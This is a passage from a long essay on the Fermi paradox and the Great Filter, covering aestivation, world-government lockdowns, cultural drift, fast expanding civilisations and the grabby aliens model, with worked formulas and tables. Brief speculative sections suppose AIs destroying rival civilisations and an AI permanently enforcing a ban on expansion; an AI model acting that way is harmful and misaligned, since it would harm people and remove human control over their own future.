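The payoffs produce this result because they include no penalty for striking. Naudé mentions that a strike could reveal the attacker's position, but he leaves that risk out of the game. Suppose the target would otherwise attack with probability h, a strike leads to the attacker's own destruction with probability d, and being destroyed is a loss of 1 for either side. A strike is then worthwhile only if h is greater than d. Neither side could easily estimate these numbers, so some AIs might hold back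 and others might not.

The same fear could make an AI expand. Naudé himself argues that civilisations have a strong incentive to colonise space before their rivals do, which would fill the sky with activity. An AI that can find and destroy every young civilisation in the galaxy probably has probes or weapons across much of it, so it has passed the filter itself even if it is a filter for its victims. Oxygen has been a sign of life in the Earth's atmosphere for about two billion years, so an AI looking for civilisations to destroy would have had plenty of time to find us.

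### An AI that spreads but hides or waits

An AI could survive but be difficult to find because it hides. Naudé notes that advanced AIs might compress their messages until they looked like noise, and *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) links accelerating technology to a narrower window for detection. Both ideas help explain why we hear no signals, but a civilisation that used most of a star's energy would also have to hide its waste heat.

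Under the aestivation hypothesis, powerful civilisations have a reason to use very little energy for now. Aestivation means sleeping through a hot season. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that old civilisations have expanded but are waiting for the universe to cool. Biological civilisations could also wait, but AIs might find it easier because they could pause their own thinking.

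The reason comes from the physics of computing. Erasing one bit of information requires at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the waste heat. A computer can avoid many erasures by running its steps reversibly, but it still has to correct errors and clear memory. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will approach a minimum of around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, so the same energy could then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. On this account, the mass of the Earth, converted entirely into energy, would support more computing then than the whole observable universe would today.

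The hypothesis requires civilisations that are much older than ours, control large regions, can defend them, and cooperate well enough that none starts early. Their waiting must also be nearly invisible. A patient civilisation could leave stars alone, because they lose only about 0.07% of their mass by shining. But black holes lock up some of the matter that would otherwise go into stars. The civilisation might prevent this by breaking up the gas clouds that form the heaviest stars, and we would then see fewer bright blue stars than expected. Moving a galaxy to avoid a collision could shine as brightly as 500 trillion suns for a billion years.

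Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilisation has no reason to wait for the universe to cool before computing. Erasing a bit ultimately uses up order, and the universe is full of order that a civilisation could use now. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and put the resulting disorder into the colder object. This uses up one bit of order for each bit erased, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

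Waiting would pay only after a civilisation had gained control of all the matter it could reach and used up the temperature differences within it. If the matter then had one uniform temperature T_R, and the background had temperature T, the number of bits it could still erase would be

N = C/(k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

where C is the heat capacity of the matter. If the background cooled from a tenth of T_R to a hundredth, N would increase about 14-fold. Sandberg and colleagues are right about the advantage of waiting in this situation, but our universe is nowhere near it. Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, a civilisation could trap some of the background radiation in containers and use it as a new place to put disorder. That would be another reason to take over more matter.

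The reply removes the main reason for waiting, though an AI could still wait for other reasons. Bennett and colleagues caution that both arguments use a simplified model of the expanding universe, and that a better model might undermine both. The reply's conclusion seems sound for the present universe, which still has plenty of hot stars and cold space.

An AI that spreads and hides could explain the great silence, but it does not meet the second condition because nothing has stopped it from spreading. Sandberg and colleagues also recognise that one unusual civilisation would break their explanation. They suggest that a single old civilisation might enforce quiet throughout its region, but we would then need to explain why it allows us to develop, or suppose that it will limit us later.

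### Why they would all have to fail

The hardest condition for a silent AI catastrophe to meet is that it must happen to nearly every civilisation, and the possibility of travel between galaxies makes this harder still. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a paper by the astronomer David Kipping, which starts from an estimate that self-replicating machines could fill a galaxy in 650,000 years. If they could, machines from other galaxies might be here too. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate, machines travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies. If each of those galaxies had produced 50 million civilisations in time, there would have been about 130 trillion civilisations in total. The expected number of expansions we would have noticed could still be no more than three.

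The best answer is that AIs do not fail independently. Every early AI might share some weakness because physics, competition or the way learning systems work is much the same everywhere, so many AIs could fail together, as copies of a program do when they contain the same bug. Garrett offers a partial explanation. He thinks every civilisation will badly misjudge AI because the pace of change will be unlike anything in its history. This explains why civilisations fail but not why their AIs also fail. A complete answer needs either one cause that destroys both or a separate cause for each.

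The most plausible weakness for AIs on different planets to share is probably dependence on fragile industry. Advanced computers may require long supply chains on any planet, and rival groups may always find AI useful in war before it can maintain itself. An early war or an attack on its makers would then destroy the AI as well. AIs seem less likely to share a limit on their goals, because developers can give them very different tasks.

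The silence can make even an unlikely common cause believable, but only to someone confident that other civilisations existed. Suppose there is initially a 1% chance that some cause stops every AI and its makers from expanding, and that without it we would almost certainly see at least one expansion if anyone else had reached our stage.

| Initial chance that nobody else reached our stage | Chance of a common cause after seeing the silence |
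|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Even someone who is almost certain that we are not alone has to weigh the common cause against every other explanation of the silence, such as interstellar travel being impossible.

The cause would also have to stop civilisations that took a different path. Some might build self-maintaining factories in space before they built a powerful AI, or might delay AI for several centuries. Garrett recommends that humanity regulate AI globally and work towards living on more than one planet. If one in a thousand of his 50 million civilisations had done both, that would be 50,000 civilisations. For AI to explain the silence, no more than about three of these could have spread visibly.

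## The case for civilisations that survive but never expand

A civilisation might avoid every disaster and still never expand into space. Hanson's 1998 argument that someone would always try to settle the stars applies only to societies competitive enough for their members to act on their own views. People can lose that freedom without dying out. Hanson thought that even people who dislike expansion should worry if humanity might not live "long enough or free enough" to have a one in a million chance of any descendant escaping into space.

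### Too little coordination and too much

Hanson's *Two Types of Future Filters*, on Overcoming Bias, sorts future filters by whether a world government would have prevented or caused them. A devastating war results from too little coordination, because people could blame it partly on their failure to create a world government once one was possible. When there is too much coordination, a world government, or an alliance that amounts to one, keeps life from spreading visibly for as long as life survives. It could suppress the technology for star travel, or allow the technology but forbid anyone to use it to settle other stars.

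Hanson thought such a lockdown "not a terribly likely scenario", but a disaster that kills everything on Earth also seemed unlikely to him, and he saw no obvious reason to rank either above the other. He was about equally worried about both, and unsure whether more or less world government would help.

*Singleton*, a LessWrong post about world government, describes the same dilemma. A single government would reduce most large risks, since nuclear war would be less likely and countries would follow a shared strategy against pandemics. But it could also become a stable tyranny with mass surveillance, which would itself be an existential risk. If a world government cut the chance of a fatal war or plague from 20% to 5%, it would improve our chance of reaching the stars only if the risk of permanent lockdown under such a tyranny were below about 16%.

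Too much coordination could help explain the silent sky because it could prevent expansion by civilisations that survive the other hazards. In the earlier example with six hazards, about 5,300 civilisations in every million survived, nearly all of them careful ones. Careful civilisations are also the most likely to have a strong world government. For only three to expand, lockdowns would have to stop all but about one in 1,800 of the survivors. That is still a very strict requirement, but much less strict than stopping all but three in a million.

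### Hanson's four endpoints

By July 2026 Hanson had come to believe that a substantial part of the filter is still ahead, and that it is mainly the risk of too much coordination, in the form of a stable, restrictive world government. He set out this view in *Our Likely Future Filter*, a post published on about 24 July that builds on *The End Of Culture*, which he had posted about a day earlier.

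He reasons from long trends. Talk, travel and trade have been merging the world's cultures, while states have become larger, more centralised and more capable. If this continues, it leads to a world government that intervenes in more of life on moral grounds and is better at repressing dissent. Our civilisation may fall first, but Hanson expects its successors to go the same way, even if AIs come to dominate society. He sees four possible endpoints:

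1. Ships leave the solar system fairly freely, and their crews' descendants soon fill the galaxy with many different cultures.
2. A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half a billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life.
3. Ships leave, but Earth's government constrains the colonists so tightly that they can never challenge it or develop freely.
4. A world government becomes so entrenched that it is in effect immortal, and it stops anyone from leaving to settle other stars.

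Hanson defines the future filter as everything that leads to one of the last three endpoints instead of free expansion. Permanently constrained colonies are a doubtful inclusion among the three, because obedient colonists could alter stars as visibly as free ones.

Hanson ranks the lockdown highest largely by elimination. A catastrophe would have to prevent recovery for half a billion years, which he thinks few could do. He mentions constrained colonies only for completeness, because controlling them "seems crazy hard". A lockdown requires control of only one star system. He expects it to become easier to maintain because, once technological innovation runs out, the government doesn't need to be especially flexible and only has to keep the abilities it already has.

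The government would also have a motive to prevent expansion, because the colonists' descendants could become strange and powerful enough to contest control of Earth. If the number of settled systems doubled every thousand years, the solar system would be one of about a thousand after ten thousand years, and one of about a million after twenty thousand. An order to a colony ten light years away would take ten years to arrive, so Earth could do little about a rebellion there. This fear is reasonable for a government that mainly wants to stay in power. But if it also thought another civilisation might arrive, it would have a reason to claim nearby stars first.

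Hanson gives no probability for any endpoint, and the evidence for a coming world government is mixed. In an earlier post, *Is World Government Inevitable?*, he called one very likely in the long run. He cited a 1951 poll in which 49% of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government with control over every nation's armed forces, and 36% did not. He also cited the endurance of the Chinese empire, which one study attributes to an ideology so appealing that the empire survived even severe military and economic crises. But the post begins with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1950 prediction that the century would end in extinction, barbarism or a single world government unless something quite unforeseeable happened, and none of the three came about.

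In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson admits that existing forms of government don't seem able to manage a whole world, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. He worries more about futarchy, a system he devised in which people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A futarchy whose goal ruled out collapse might get us to the stars. If its goal was to preserve itself while pleasing its residents, it might block every rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. Even then, the ban on rivals would hold only if something survived to enforce it, since another species could evolve on an empty planet.

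A reader replies that the bodies most like a world government, such as the United Nations and the European Union, are getting weaker. This is a fair objection to a forecast for this century, but a few decades of decline are weak evidence about the next thousand years.

### How a world culture could drift

A ban on leaving would be easier to maintain if people no longer wanted to leave. Value drift, a gradual change in what a civilisation wants that nobody chose, could have that effect. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a post on the blog Nothing Human, quotes Hanson's account of it. Hanson starts from the idea that humans owe their success mainly to copying one another. In his account, groups with useful customs did better than their neighbours, and the customs spread even if nobody knew why they worked.

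Cultural evolution needs many different cultures, strong selection among them, slow change within each one, and surroundings that don't change too fast. In *We Need Elites To Value Adaption*, Hanson says all four "have gone bad". Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into one dominant culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures rarely die out now, because of health, wealth and peace. Activists push for large changes that have little to do with what helps a society survive. Surroundings also change fast, with the world economy doubling in less than twenty years. Technology and business methods still improve quickly, because people and firms can vary them separately. Hanson is concerned about shared norms, which are hard for anyone to change alone.

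A formula from population genetics gives a rough idea of why the number of cultures matters. If a new variant appears in one of n equal groups, and gives that group an advantage s, the chance that it eventually spreads to all of them is

(1 − e⁻²ˢ)/(1 − e⁻²ⁿˢ)

A harmful custom with a 1% disadvantage (s = −0.01) would spread to every group in a population of a thousand groups only about one 24-millionth as often as a harmless one. With a hundred groups it would do so 32% as often, and with ten groups 91% as often. These numbers are only an illustration, because real cultures differ in size and deliberately borrow from one another. But they support Hanson's point that selection weakens when few separate groups remain.

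Hanson's forecast is less convincing. He expects the population to fall, innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to repopulate the Earth over several centuries. He relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, but Nothing Human points out that Jones says his results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks that scientific institutions have made progress depend much less on population size.

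Even if Hanson is right, this kind of collapse is not a filter. Other groups would replace us because they have more children, so selection would be working again. Once they had filled the Earth and divided into rival cultures, some would have the same reasons to expand that Hanson described in 1998.

### When value drift would be silent

Value drift can explain the silence only if it removes the wish to expand before a civilisation has spread. If values change after the spread has begun, the civilisation is still visible. Its colonists might reject their ancestors' values and still take stars apart for energy. Hanson expected colonies to differ in culture, language and even body form, but much less in choices that would put them at a serious competitive disadvantage.

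Drift of this visible kind could still be an existential catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI might cause one without seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to function. As AI takes over work, decisions and even companionship, that need disappears. People who resist the change lose out to those who don't, and the loss of human influence could become irreversible. But the competition that drives this process also rewards growth, so it gives the resulting civilisation no reason not to expand.

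Silent drift has a different problem, which is that it has to last. Suppose a stay-at-home culture has some small chance of starting to expand in any thousand-year period. Half a billion years contains 500,000 such periods. To keep the total chance of expansion at 1 in 250, Hanson's figure if a tenth of the filter is ahead, the chance in each period could be no more than about 8 in a billion. Since drift has no fixed direction, something else would have to keep the culture from expanding.

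### Older accounts of a civilisation at rest

Immortality could keep a civilisation from expanding. Carl Sagan and William Newman proposed this in the early 1980s, in a passage that Nielsen (2017) quotes in *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel*. People who never die of old age would have to limit births strictly, and they would be safer at home than on a starship. If caution is partly inherited, natural selection would gradually remove anyone without a passion for long life. The resulting civilisation would have "a profound commitment to stasis", even over cosmic timescales.

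The argument assumes that cautious and adventurous people leave equal numbers of descendants at first, but settlement would change that. If nine in ten expeditions died, but each one that succeeded sent out twenty more, the number of settlements would double every generation and reach about a billion after thirty. Selection favours whoever leaves the most descendants, even if most of the travellers die. Immortals would also have to leave home eventually, because their star will not last forever.

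Resource limits may also keep civilisations from expanding. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, 2009) questions the assumption that civilisations can keep growing exponentially. If rapid growth is as unsustainable across a galaxy as it may be on Earth, civilisations that attempt it collapse, and those that survive grow slowly or not at all.

The argument that exponential growth cannot last is clearly right. At 1% a year, a population grows a hundred-billionfold in about 2,500 years, which is enough to put a population the size of the original around every star in the galaxy, in a fraction of the time light takes to cross it. But expansion doesn't require growth at anything like this rate. At a hundredth of light speed, Bostrom's probes would settle the galaxy in about twenty million years, and most of the settled systems could have stopped growing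 long before then. To explain the silence, the limits on growth would have to stop slow expansion as well as fast.

Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett (2022) offered a related explanation in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*. They started from studies of cities, which find that output and energy use rise faster than population. If output Y grows as

dY/dt = aYᵝ

where a is a constant and β is greater than 1, it would become infinite after a finite time,

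1/[(β − 1)g]

where g is the current growth rate. With β at 1.15 and growth at 2% a year, that time is 333 years. At 4% it is 167 years. Since nothing real can become infinite, a crisis arrives first, and the society needs a major innovation to postpone it. The crises come closer and closer together until innovation can no longer keep up.

Wong and Bartlett suggested that a planet-wide civilisation, connected like a single city, would burn out unless it foresaw the danger and chose equilibrium over growth. In either case we would see no expansion. Their argument depends on patterns in human cities also holding for whole planets and other species, which nobody can check. Burnout would also probably leave survivors who could try again, and equilibrium would prevent expansion only if every group able to leave took part.

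### One group is enough

Loss of interest in expansion may not explain a silent sky, because a few dissenters in a civilisation could still expand. Nielsen notes that if only 1% of seven billion people wanted to explore the stars, there would still be 70 million explorers. He also expects risk tolerance to vary within any species, so some individuals would go because of the danger.

A reader of Overcoming Bias doubts that anyone would leave for another star. We haven't colonised the deep ocean as insurance against asteroids, and few people would want to live where every message arrives five years late. The reader also thinks that technology makes people increasingly dependent on one another, until perhaps they can no more leave than mitochondria can leave a cell. Hanson replies that starships could become much cheaper over the coming millennia, and that the five-year delay would let colonists'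 cultures develop separately.

The argument from dependence is the strongest of these, because even people who want to leave can't if their survival requires the industry of a whole planet. But automated factories would remove this obstacle, so the argument holds only if a civilisation fails to develop them for an extremely long time. Without a ban, a single dissenting group would probably succeed in leaving eventually.

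A ban would have to stop nearly every attempt. If one group tried to leave every century, there would be five million attempts in half a billion years. To keep the total chance of expansion at 1 in 250, each attempt could have at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. A government could do this by preventing attempts from starting. Launching a ship with everything a colony needs is much harder to hide than making a virus in a laboratory, and a government that controlled all the large power stations and launch sites might need to police little else, although replicators could make the necessary ship very small.

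Selection favours expanders only if different groups can compete, and a world government might end that competition. When imperial China gave up exploration, Europe carried on, but a world government would leave no independent rival to do the same. Hanson made his 1998 argument for expansion conditional on such competition, so it is consistent with his argument for a lockdown, which describes how that condition might fail.

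### A ban that lasts half a billion years

A ban on expansion has to outlast every change in the government that enforces it. One reader remarks that ancient Egypt, the longest-lived civilisation, lasted only three or four thousand years. Another expects a world government's skills to decay through lack of use. For a government to have even odds of lasting half a billion years, its chance of collapse each year must be no more than about one in 720 million. A state that lasts 4,000 years on average has a yearly risk about 180,000 times higher.

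Hanson's own theory of cultural drift makes a lasting ban on expansion harder to believe. He holds that cultures without rivals drift and decay, and a world government would have no rivals. One reader asks him how its culture could avoid drifting for half a billion years, since drift should eventually end the ban.

Hanson agrees that culture probably decays without competition, but replies that a stable, limiting government "might only appear after many cycles" of civilisations rising and falling. This is plausible even if stable governments are rare, because unstable ones would fall and be replaced until a stable one appeared. If only one world government in a thousand were stable, and each cycle lasted 10,000 years, a stable one would appear after about ten million years on average. Earth has time for fifty such waits.

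The difficulty is that every cycle is also a chance to escape. Hanson tells another reader that free expansion is permanent too, because nobody can reverse it once colonists fill the galaxy. Suppose each civilisation has a chance e of expanding and a chance l of creating a permanent lockdown, and otherwise falls and makes way for another. If there is time for enough cycles, the planet's chance of ever expanding is

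e/(e + l)

This result depends only on how common lockdowns are compared with escapes, so adding more cycles does not change it. The last column of the table assumes that one civilisation in a hundred creates a permanent lockdown.

| Planet's chance of ever expanding | Lockdowns needed for each escape | Highest chance of escape per civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 250 | 249 | 1 in 24,900 |
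| 3 in a million | about 333,000 | about 1 in 33 million |

The requirement in the top row seems possible, but the one in the bottom row is very hard to believe. It would mean that practically every civilisation formed a world government before it could reach the stars, and that even the governments that later fell prevented escape until the end. Our own case gives some reason to doubt this, since we have already sent several probes out of the solar system and have no world government. A working colony ship is much harder to build than a probe, so a world government could still come first here, but it is hard to see why that would happen on nearly every planet.

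In October 2026 Hanson wrote that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless we find new ways to make cultures adapt. Without a permanent lockdown, that cycle would give a planet's civilisations thousands of chances to expand. So his explanation of the silence works only if the rare stable government arises before the first successful colony.

### Whether AI could make the ban permanent

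AI could avoid the decay and drift raised in these objections much better than any human institution, because an AI enforcing a ban on expansion would not grow old, forget its training or leave power to an heir with different ideas. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, considers how the future could become locked in, with early decisions having effects that last for a very long time. It describes some mechanisms that give people greater control over the future and others that reduce disruption, and concludes that such persistence is likely soon.

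Copying errors need not be a serious obstacle either. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its instructions, each with a one in a million chance of corruption every year, and repairs any copy that disagrees with the other two. The chance that two copies fail in the same year is about 3 in a trillion, which adds up to about 0.15% over half a billion years. With five copies, the chance that a majority ever fails in the same year over that period is about 5 in a billion. These figures assume that failures are independent, and extra copies don't help if the instructions are ambiguous in a situation nobody foresaw.

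A fast enough advance in AI could also create the world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that how far the leading AI project pulls ahead of the rest of the world depends on how fast progress is, how long it continues, and whether the project can manage without outsiders. The essay says we can't rule out an advance that is extreme in all three respects. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% risk that a group of no more than two dozen people will gain lasting control over humanity, assuming that someone builds superintelligence by 2100 and that it reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, because a company acting alone would have to get past its own government.

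These figures are largely guesses, but even certainty that AI would concentrate power wouldn't be enough to explain a silent sky, because an AI can preserve a decision to settle the galaxy as faithfully as a decision to stay at home. If every civilisation ended up under permanent control and one in ten ruling groups wanted a larger empire, a tenth of all civilisations would expand. For the total chance of expansion to be 1 in 250, no more than one ruling group in 250 could choose it. A far larger share of rulers in human history have had such ambitions, though few of them had to fear being overtaken by their own colonies.

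In *The End Of Culture*, Hanson suggests that AIs might end cultural drift soon after replacing people throughout the economy, because markets already run most of the AI world and would keep selecting for what works. But he told a reader who expected AI to upset all our plans that the problems would "still continue even with AGI", meaning AI as capable as people across the board. If AIs keep competing, some of them should expand, but a single government that controlled them all would have better tools for a lockdown than any earlier state.

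Permanent AI control therefore strengthens the case that a lockdown could last, but adds little to the case that nearly every civilisation would have one. It also means that many locked-down civilisations should still exist. If a million civilisations in our galaxy had entered lockdown at times spread evenly over the last five billion years, and each had then lasted half a billion years, about 100,000 of them would exist now. A government could forbid settlement of other stars and still let its people build energy collectors around their own, so to explain a silent sky, these civilisations would also have to be hard to detect.

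## Whether a fast expansion would be seen before it arrived

A civilisation expanding at almost the speed of light could rebuild thousands of galaxies and still be hard to see, because it would arrive soon after the light that revealed it. The case against unaligned AI as the filter depends on our being able to see an expanding AI, so it does not cover one that spreads this fast. The same exception applies to any replicators that travel between stars, whoever built them, but not to planet-bound replicators, which stop when they run out of plants and animals.

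### The gap between the light and the front

Suppose that space is not expanding, and that a civilisation at distance d starts to spread in all directions at speed v. Its light takes d/c years to reach us and its front takes d/v, so we could see it coming for

d/v − d/c

years. From 100 million light years away, that is about 11 million years at 90% of light speed, and about one million at 99%. Astronomers who happened to be alive at the time would have plenty of warning. But a million years is only about 0.02% of the Earth's history, so a species that appears at a random moment will probably miss it.

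The same geometry tells us how many of the expansions within view are still on their way. Take all those that began t years ago. Light has reached us from the ones within a distance ct, and the front has reached us from the ones within vt. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so the share that we could see but that have not yet arrived is

1 − (v/c)³

The share is the same for every t, so it doesn't matter when expansions began, as long as they began evenly across space. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) finds the same factor in an expanding universe.

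If expansions leave no room for newcomers, people like us can exist only where none has arrived, which is a selection effect. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains this with a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light. Its light forms a thin shell just ahead of the front, and only people inside that shell can see the sphere before it reaches them.

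Let M be the average number of expansions whose light should have reached a given place by now. If none of them has arrived there, the chance that its inhabitants see none either is

e^(−M[1 − (v/c)³])

The table gives the highest M that leaves a 5% chance of an empty sky, and the share of places that would have escaped so far if M were that high.

| Speed | Warning from 100 million light years | Share in view but not yet arrived | Highest M | Places that escape |
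|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 100 million years | 87.5% | 3.4 | 65% |
| 0.9c | 11 million years | 27% | 11 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 0.99c | 1 million years | 3% | 101 | 1 in 4 × 10⁴² |
| 0.999c | 100,000 years | 0.3% | 1,001 | 1 in 10⁴³³ |

An empty sky is weak evidence against very fast expansions. It is less clear whether the fact that none has reached us is also evidence against them. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) compares two ways of reasoning about this. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random draw from the observers who exist. All of them live in places no expansion has reached, so finding ourselves in such a place is not evidence against fast expansions, however rare such places are. Under the self-indication assumption, however, a universe where expansions have reached almost everywhere is less likely, because it would contain so few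 observers like us.

The choice between self-sampling and self-indication makes a large difference. Suppose expansions travel at 99% of light speed and M is equally likely at first to be 0.1 or 10. Under self-sampling, the empty sky lowers the probability that M is 10 only from 50% to 43%. Under self-indication, the probability falls to about 0.5%, even if civilisations like ours arise a hundred times as often when M is 10. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right, so nobody can say with confidence how much we can infer from the silence about very fast expansions.

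### How full the universe could be

Olson also works out how likely we are to see at least one expansion when a fraction h of the universe already belongs to such civilisations:

1 − (1 − h)^((c/v)³ − 1)

This does not depend on how often expansions begin, or on when they began.

| Share of the universe already taken | Chance of seeing one at 0.5c | At 0.9c | At 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 4% | 0.3% |
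| 50% | 99% | 23% | 2% |
| 90% | practically certain | 58% | 7% |

If civilizations expand at 99% of light speed, they could already have reached nine tenths of the universe and we would probably still see nothing. But if they expand at half the speed of light, an empty sky is strong evidence that they have not yet reached most of it.

To set an upper limit on how often expansions begin, Olson assumes that humanity is not extremely late among civilisations that find their galaxy untouched. At that limit, we would be among the last 7% to 10% of them, and about 63% of galaxies would already be taken. If expansions travelled at 90% of light speed, we would expect to see only 0.37 of them. By his formulas, the average visible expansion would cover about 0.7% of the sky, or roughly 1,500 times the area of the full Moon.

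The rate at which expansions begin could be much lower than this bound. If it is more than about ten times lower, we should not expect to see any fast expansions. Since our uncertainty about the rate covers many powers of ten, Olson thinks we should expect an empty sky beyond the Milky Way by default. His earlier paper, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2015), reaches a compatible result for civilisations that fill at least one galaxy. It covers 81 scenarios, and in nearly all the plausible ones the nearest visible example is so far away that the expansion of the universe affects the distance.

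Kipping uses an even simpler model, with only a speed, a starting date and a rate at which each galaxy produces expansions. In a universe of constant size, the share of galaxies still untouched after a time T is

e^(−[λT + (π/3)nλv³T⁴])

where λ is the rate per galaxy and n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The first term covers expansions that begin in the galaxy itself, and the second covers those that arrive from elsewhere. Because the second term grows as the fourth power of time, the universe fills slowly at first and then very quickly.

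Kipping accounts for the expansion of the universe itself and assumes that no galaxy produced a spreading civilization until 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. He finds that half the universe is full today if one galaxy in a million has ever produced a civilization that spreads at a tenth of light speed. At nearly light speed, one galaxy in a billion is enough. The range of rates between a mostly empty universe and a nearly full one is narrow. Ten times the rate that half fills the universe would fill 99.9% of it, and a tenth of that rate would leave 93% empty.

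Kipping assumes that an expansion prevents new observers like us from appearing, but not that it would be visible from far away. If expansions are visible, slow ones are much easier to rule out. By Olson's formula, if expansions at a tenth of the speed of light had filled half the universe, we would be practically certain to see at least one. The selection effect therefore matters mostly for expansions faster than about half the speed of light.

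Kipping finds that, under the self-indication assumption, the number of observers like us is greatest when 63% of the universe is full. This matches Olson's upper bound because both calculations find the maximum of the same function. Kipping also argues that the assumption indirectly supports the existence of expansions. It favours a universe crowded with civilisations, which is not what we see, so something must be keeping their numbers down. He accepts that something other than expansions could do this. A future filter that quietly ended most civilisations soon after they reached our stage would explain the same facts.

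### Grabby aliens

The best-known model of this kind began with the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last about two thousand times as long. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that most civilisations should appear around those stars, far in the future.

The paper bases this on the theory of hard steps. If life has to pass n hard steps, each with a small constant chance of happening per unit of time, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance. The paper calculates that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than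 50 billion years.

The paper proposes a deadline to explain why we are early. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a speed common to all such civilisations, visibly changes the space it takes, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. The deadline is the time when grabby civilisations have filled the universe. After that, no new civilisation can see an empty sky, so any that sees one must have appeared earlier, however long small stars go on shining.

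We can estimate each of the model's three parameters from something we already know. The chance that a region has produced a grabby civilisation by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, where n is the power and k sets the timescale.

The power n is the number of hard steps, which can be estimated from Earth's history. If life had about 5.4 billion years to pass these steps, each should have taken about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years, and about the same amount of time should remain after the last one. Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion more years, which suggests 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

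"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates the timescale from today's date. Humanity might become grabby within ten million years, so the paper treats the present as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. It argues that this works even if we never expand, just as someone on a strange planet can judge its gravity by estimating how high they could jump, without jumping.

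In a simulation with a power of 6 and an expansion speed of half the speed of light, at least three quarters of new grabby civilisations could already see another one. We see none, so the paper concludes that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

This speed must be measured relative to the galaxies the front passes. A probe that coasts across an expanding universe gradually slows relative to its surroundings. One launched at half the speed of light would slow to about 28% of the speed of light by the time distances between galaxies had doubled. Hanson and colleagues assume that colonists stop, gather resources and set off again, so the front keeps its speed. The direct flights that Armstrong and Sandberg propose would arrive later than such a front and be visible for longer.

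By these estimates, about one galaxy in a million produces a grabby civilisation, and such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we or our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

That implies a much smaller Great Filter than the 22 powers of ten Hanson calculated in 1998. The paper assumes an average galaxy has about 100 million stars, so one galaxy in a million means one star in 10¹⁴. Kipping's figure for the density of stars would make it about one in 10¹⁶. Part of the difference from 1998 is that, in the new model, there is hardly anyone in the young, distant universe, which makes up most of what we can see. If a tenth of the filter's powers of ten are still ahead of us, our chance of getting through is between about 1 in 25 and 1 in 40, compared with 1 in 160 for the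 1998 filter.

Suppose that only one civilisation in R becomes grabby and the rest stay quiet. With a power of 6, R would have to be more than 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active there now, R would have to be more than ten million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. An R of 10,000 amounts to a future filter of four powers of ten, so if the model is right, finding a quiet neighbour would be very bad news for our chances of expanding.

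### Doubts about the model

The empty sky cannot count as evidence for the grabby aliens model, because Hanson and colleagues used it to choose its expansion speed. The evidence has to come from our early arrival, so the case for the model is only as strong as the claim that we are early.

Part of that claim depends on hard steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute in their reassessment of the theory. Kipping thinks their criticism weakens the model's impact, and he left hard steps out of his own model partly for that reason. Civilisations could expand to fill the universe even without hard steps. But if the chance of a civilisation appearing does not rise steeply with time, it is much less surprising that we are here already.

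The claim also depends on red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, having inhabitants. About three quarters of all stars are red dwarfs. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) tries to explain both why we live early in the age of stars and why we do not live around a red dwarf. Neither fact is surprising if red dwarfs never produce observers. A deadline for the whole universe explains the early date but not the type of star. By the paper's figures, the two facts are about 70 times less likely under the deadline than if red dwarfs are barren.

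Hanson and colleagues anticipated this alternative and object that ruling out red dwarfs assumes advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth. The usual problems with planets around such stars, such as losing their atmospheres, may matter little on worlds covered by deep oceans. This is a fair reason not to rule red dwarfs out, but if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, their own calculation with six hard steps puts us at most among the first 10.6% of civilisations. Arriving that early is a mild coincidence that hardly needs a special explanation, so the model would lose much of its evidence if red dwarfs are barren.

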